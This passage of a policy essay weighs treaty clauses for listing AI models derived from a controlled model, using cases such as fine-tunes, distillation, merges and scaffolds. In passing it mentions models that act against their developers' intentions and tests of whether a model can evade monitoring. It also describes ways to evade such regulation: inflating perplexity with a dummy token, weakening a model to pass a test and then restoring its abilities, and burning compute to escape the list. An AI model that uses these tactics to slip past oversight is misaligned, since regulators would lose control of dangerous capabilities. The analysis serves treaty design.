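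Venture Square reports that Naver's model was among the four that passed on performance, but fell short when the ministry judged its independence by technical, policy and ethical standards. The fifth group, led by NC AI, was eliminated because of its scores. The government had planned to eliminate only one team.

Outsiders can't easily assess the decision. The ministry did not publish the entrants' scores for each item, according to Bizhankook, which describes the relevant criterion as freedom from external control or interference. That wording doesn't obviously exclude a borrowed encoder. Once Naver had a copy of the weights, Alibaba could not switch them off, though Naver would still depend on Alibaba or its own engineers for an improved version. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* reports that the evaluators did not consider Naver's explanation. Teams had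 ten days to object, and the ministry planned to recruit another group, which eliminated teams could apply to join. Naver said it respected the decision and was not considering another attempt.

A treaty list would face the same question if someone joined L's vision encoder to a language model trained from scratch. A comparison of weights could show a perfect match in the encoder and none anywhere else, and averaging over the whole model would hide the match. If L were listed for its hacking ability, the encoder alone would probably contain little of what worried the regulator. The Korean ministry was instead concerned about dependence on foreign technology, so it had more reason to object to a single part.

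Because Naver admitted the facts, a more precise rule would have decided its case without a similarity test. The ministry could have banned all outside weights, or required only the language model to start from random weights and let entrants declare other borrowed parts. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* reports that after the January decision, officials considered setting separate standards and points for training "from scratch" in the next round.

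Naver could still win state-backed AI work after the finding. In September, The Korea Times (2026) reported that a Naver-led group had beaten one led by SK Telecom for a government project to build a Korean cybersecurity model.

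## Which rule of inheritance would suit a treaty list?

The best single rule is probably a presumption that a model descended from a listed one is also listed until its holder shows that it lacks the ability for which the parent was listed. That rule would still miss G, the unlisted model with a powerful scaffold, so the treaty would also need a way to list models and systems for what they can do. The alternatives are simpler, but each gets at least one ordinary case badly wrong.

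### Five draft clauses

Suppose a treaty lists L because L can break into well-defended corporate networks. The parties now want a short clause on what else the listing covers, and have five drafts:

- Descent rule: "Parties shall treat as listed every model whose weights derive from a listed model's weights, in whole or in part, through any number of steps."
- Release rule: "Parties shall treat a model derived from a listed model's weights as listed until the training added to it exceeds one third of the listed model's training compute."
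- Capability rule: "Parties shall treat as listed any model or system that matches a listed model's results on the tests in the annex, within the stated margin."
- Presumption: "Parties shall presume that a model is listed if its weights derive from a listed model's, or if its developer knowingly trained it mainly on a listed model's outputs. The holder may rebut this by showing that the model lacks the ability for which the parent was listed."
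- Developer rule: "Each party shall apply the controls in the annex to all the models and systems of any company in its territory that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI."

The developer rule adapts a proposal for American law from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025).

An inspector applying the descent rule only has to establish where the weights came from, not what the model can do, who altered it or how much compute they used. This is an advantage because a fine-tune costing a few tens of dollars can change a model's abilities, and tests may not detect the change.

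Under the release rule, a model's ancestry can stop mattering. Cursor did about three quarters of the training behind Composer 2, so it would be odd to treat that model for ever as a version of Moonshot's. Compute is also practical to regulate. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says it is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model and fairly easy to define, measure and verify.

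The capability rule is based on what makes a model dangerous. A government worried about hacking has no reason to care whether a hacking model's weights came from L. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to commission a definition of frontier models based on the abilities relevant to the risks. A treaty list would usually do better with a fixed capability level than with the EU's moving comparison, under which L could drop off the list while remaining just as good at breaking into networks.

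The presumption puts the burden of proof on the person who altered the model, who knows what was changed. It also addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, since finding one would bring them under regulation. Under the presumption, an untested model stays listed, so developers gain nothing by not testing. The rule can cover distilled models such as D from the start because developers can rebut the presumption. Without that exit, it would permanently list a great many harmless models.

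Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for the developer rule by comparing AI companies with banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous. They think AI services are more like the bank's product. The developer rule also covers dangers that belong to no single model, such as a stolen training method, a hundred small models working together, or a capable agent paired with a weaker model that has knowledge of biological weapons. Within a covered company, nobody has to work out which model descends from which.

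### The clauses applied to cases A to G

The table assumes that outsiders hold or made all seven, and that each outsider spends far less than $1 billion a year on AI.

| Case | Descent | Release | Capability | Presumption | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quantised copy | Listed | Listed | Listed, if the margin allows for rounding | Listed | Not covered |
| B: small fine-tune | Listed | Listed | Probably listed | Listed unless its maker shows the skill is gone | Not covered |
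| C: long continued training | Listed | Released | Almost certainly listed | Listed, with little hope of rebuttal | Not covered |
| D: distilled student | Not listed | Not listed | Listed only if it matches L at hacking | Listed at first, probably released | Not covered |
| E: average of L and B | Listed | Listed | Probably listed | Listed unless its maker shows the skill is gone | Not covered |
| F: agent system calling L | L is listed, F is not | L is listed, F is not | F is listed as a system | L is listed, F is not | L's developer is covered, F's maker is not |
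| G: unlisted model with strong scaffold | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Not covered |

The developer column is nearly empty because deriving a model costs little. Even L might not be covered. Its training compute cost about $300 million at the price used earlier, so a developer with few staff and few failed experiments could build it without spending $1 billion in a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer their figure only as an illustration, and a treaty could set a lower one. But B's maker spent $10,000, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover much of the software industry.

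A's listing under the capability rule depends on the pass mark. If the mark were L's own average score, L would fail about half its retests by chance, and A, which is slightly less accurate, would fail more often. The mark has to be far enough below L's average to allow for both the noise in the tests and the small losses from quantising.

F becomes a listed system under the capability rule even though the treaty already controls the L inside it. The overlap is useful because F's maker would otherwise have no duties. An app that uses L only to translate menus would stay off the list, since its users couldn't get it to break into anything.

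The presumption puts D on the list at first, but its maker would probably get it taken off unless most of the trillion tokens had been about hacking.

### A compute threshold can work in either direction

The release rule uses the same one-third threshold as the EU's guidance. Crossing it gives C's maker duties in the EU, but under the release rule it takes C off the list, even though C is the descendant most likely to outperform L.

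The two versions also encourage opposite kinds of cheating. A modifier in the EU has a reason to underreport compute, while a holder under the release rule would want to overreport it, or could buy compute and waste it. The threshold for L is 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $100 million, and the holder could spend it on "training" that changes the model too little to matter. The holder would then have an uncontrolled copy of L for a third of what L cost to train.

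Counting successive changes together also has opposite effects under the EU's rules and the release rule. In the earlier example of four companies that each retrain L just below the EU's threshold, it would close a gap in the EU's rules but create one under the release rule, because the model would leave the list partway through the second company's training.

Drafters who like the idea behind the release rule could make the threshold trigger a new assessment instead of a release. C would remain listed as a descendant of L until the regulator had tested it and either given it its own entry or released it.

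### What treaty proposals do about derived models

Most published proposals would control training instead of keeping a list of models, so they deal with derived models only indirectly. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), sets out a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes training compute as an initial filter for models that may be dangerous. It also reports disagreement about whether thresholds should count pre-training alone or also later training and the computation a model uses when it runs. Counting pre-training alone would leave out C's extra reinforcement learning, and scaffolds like G's would affect the total only if it included computation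 at run time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much more specific. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, drafted it in November 2025. It has three thresholds:

- Parties must ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They must ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP.
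- They must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it.

Any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect counts as post-training. If L is such a model, C's training is 1,200 times the limit and therefore illegal. B uses exactly 10^22 FLOP, and the draft is unclear on whether such a run must be reported, because it requires reports above that figure and exempts runs below it. These limits don't apply to A, E or F, since A and E involve no training run and F only sends prompts to L. Nobody could legally train G's model from scratch, because it took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but anyone who already had it could add the scaffold.

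D would need approval, because its own training used 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute used to generate D's training text with L was much larger, but it doesn't count because L wasn't being trained. Neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training mentions distillation. But training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft counts data generation among the methods for creating frontier models. So the agreement's technical body could probably block distillation by leaving it off the list.

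As in the EU, models with more added training face tighter control. MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit capability, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That is a good reason to use compute in a treaty about future training runs, but a weaker one for a list of derived models, because B, C and D already exist and a regulator can test them.

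Compute limits also go out of date. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match L with 10^26 FLOP a year later.

### Can one number stand for capability?

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set common limits. If pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token of a test text with n tokens, then

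loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pₜ and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower is better for both.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. If so, measuring how well a model predicts text gets close to the source of its abilities. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own figures. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders reportedly called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

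Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in efficiency. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. A list that relied on the 10^26 threshold in American law would have missed these models.

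The reply came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
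|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss figure look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

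To game such a rule, a developer could add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and make the model give it half the probability at every step. The probability of every real token would halve, so the loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.69, and the perplexity would double. Software that blocks the meaningless token and rescales the other probabilities would restore the original model exactly. An inspector would catch a trick this crude, but there may be subtler versions.

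Later training adds a lot of capability even when perplexity stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability rose by 6.9 points a year at a given perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

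Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens. Ivanov avoided this problem for open models by running them all on the same recent text and correcting for differences in how they split it. A regulator with access to closed models could do the same.

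A perplexity rule would work like a descent rule for fine-tunes. B had no pretraining of its own, so its pretraining loss is L's. This would keep B on the list whatever its maker did to it, but the regulator would have to know that B came from L. If the regulator instead measured the finished model's perplexity, a fine-tune that made B worse at predicting ordinary web pages could take it off the list without reducing its ability to hack.

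Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Under a treaty, a very low loss could therefore be a reason to list a model, but a high loss should never be enough to release one from the list. Kaplan would add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the capability score could decide most disputes about derived models. A list concerned with hacking could not rely on any single score, so its annex would need hacking tests.

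### Four hard situations

#### Many small changes in sequence

The descent rule and the presumption handle repeated fine-tuning well, because the hundredth fine-tune of L still descends from L. The capability rule needs a schedule for retesting, since a model that narrowly fails today may pass after ten minor updates. The parties could require a new test after a set amount of training or a set number of months, whichever comes first.

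A company might get around the developer rule by splitting into several firms, though not by spreading its work across many models. To prevent this, the treaty would have to add up the spending of related firms.

The MIRI draft applies its limits to each training run separately, but its chip rules restrict how much a developer could do through a long series of runs just below 10^22 FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may operate a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A cluster at that limit could perform at most about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, so it would need 240 years to do C's training.

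#### Long and mixed ancestry

A descent rule without a limit covers more and more models. After ten rounds of averaging with unlisted models, L's share of the weights is 1/1,024, but the resulting model still counts as a descendant. The treaty can't easily exempt models with small shares, because the size of the share is a poor guide to how a model behaves. Under the presumption, such a model would also start out listed, but its maker could show that it had lost L's skill.

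The release rule needs an extra sentence for merges. Suppose C has left the list and someone averages its weights with L's. The merged model descends from L directly, with no added training, and also through C, with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of added training. The parties should count the least training along any line of descent, which is zero here, so that nobody can get L off the list by merging it with C.

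A new model can also descend from a listed one through ideas. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that discovers a better architecture, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the compute threshold. They ask whether the new model should count as covered, and whether the answer changes if people contributed much of the discovery. None of the three descent-based clauses covers the new model, because it contains none of the older model's weights and didn't learn mainly from that model's outputs. Excluding it from these clauses is sensible, because AI systems now contribute to so much research that tracing ideas would soon connect almost every new model to a listed one, and the capability rule still covers the new model if it is dangerous.

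#### A derivative deliberately made weaker

Some holders will weaken L because they want a small, cheap tool, and others because they want a model that fails the test and recovers its capabilities afterwards. The descent rule keeps both kinds of model on the list, so a company that prunes L into an email sorter stays under the controls permanently. Under the release rule, that company could get its sorter off the list only by adding 10^26 FLOP of training that the sorter doesn't need. A simple capability test would release both kinds, including the model designed to recover.

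To tell them apart, testers have to try to restore the missing skill, much as OpenAI tried to produce the most dangerous version of gpt-oss. A budget of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000 and equal all the compute used to train B. If the skill comes back within that budget, the model stays listed. This check matters only if other people will get the weights or be able to fine-tune the model. A company that sells access to a fixed service could have a lighter test if it keeps the weights secure.

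#### A listed model whose weights are already public

No treaty clause can recall copies of L that people have already downloaded. The descent rule would put thousands of hobbyists in breach without making the skill any harder to obtain. The developer rule is weaker still, because L's developer no longer controls what happens to L, and most of those who now control it work on too small a scale for the rule to cover them.

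MIRI's researchers counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. They concluded that stopping people from using those models isn't feasible, but stopping large modifications is. The draft therefore leaves B alone, or nearly so, and bans C.

That is the right priority for public models. Anyone who wants L's abilities can download L, so controlling a weaker descendant achieves little, whereas C may offer something new. The parties could therefore exempt descendants of a public model from the presumption unless someone has retrained them heavily or tests show that they are more dangerous than the original. A compute threshold works well here, provided that crossing it brings a descendant under control rather than releasing it from control.

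### Who has to prove what, and how a model leaves the list

| Rule | What the regulator must prove | What the holder must prove | Way off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | The weights came from L | Nothing | The parties remove L, or exempt a class of descendants |
| Release | The weights came from L | The amount of training added | Crossing the threshold, preferably followed by a test |
| Capability | The model or system passes the tests | Nothing | Failing a retest, including an attempt to restore the skill |
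| Presumption | The weights came from L, or L wrote most of the training text | The model lacks L's listed ability | A successful petition, or an exemption for its class |
| Developer | The company's spending | Nothing, unless it disputes the figure | Spending below the threshold for several years |

The descent rule is the hardest on holders because nothing they do to their own model can change its status. The rule therefore depends on the parties' willingness to remove models from the list. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's proposal, whose limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. A treaty could require the parties to review each entry every two years and renew it by vote.

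The capability rule is the hardest on regulators. They have to find the model, get access to it and pay for the tests. The model is unrestricted until they finish, so its holder has a strong reason to delay. A duty to submit any model above a modest size for testing would help, but it would also apply to many developers who have never used a listed model.

A company's spending should be fairly simple to prove, because accounts are easier to audit than weights, but it is harder to prove that the company follows the controls. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. A company that drops below the spending threshold should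 keep its duties for any dangerous models it still holds. Otherwise, it could escape those duties by moving the models to a small subsidiary.

Under the presumption, the regulator has to establish descent before the holder has to prove anything. A match from mass screening shouldn't be enough without a more precise test of the weights, a reliable record or an admission. For a student like D, the regulator would have to rely mainly on records.

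The petition could work like a petition to delist hazardous waste, with the model staying listed while the regulator decides. The parties would need to exempt common harmless classes in advance, such as fixed services that do one narrow job, to keep the number of petitions manageable. They should also set a deadline for decisions, so that a slow regulator doesn't turn the presumption into a permanent ban.

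A release from the list should cover only the exact weights the regulator tested, identified by a hash. Any later fine-tune would be presumed listed again unless it fell within an exempt class. Otherwise someone could get a weakened model removed from the list and then restore its capabilities.

To keep mistakes reversible, the regulator could at first allow holders only to sell access, then allow them to publish the weights after a year without trouble. The parties would also need a fast way to relist a model. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The same power would work for relisting individual models.
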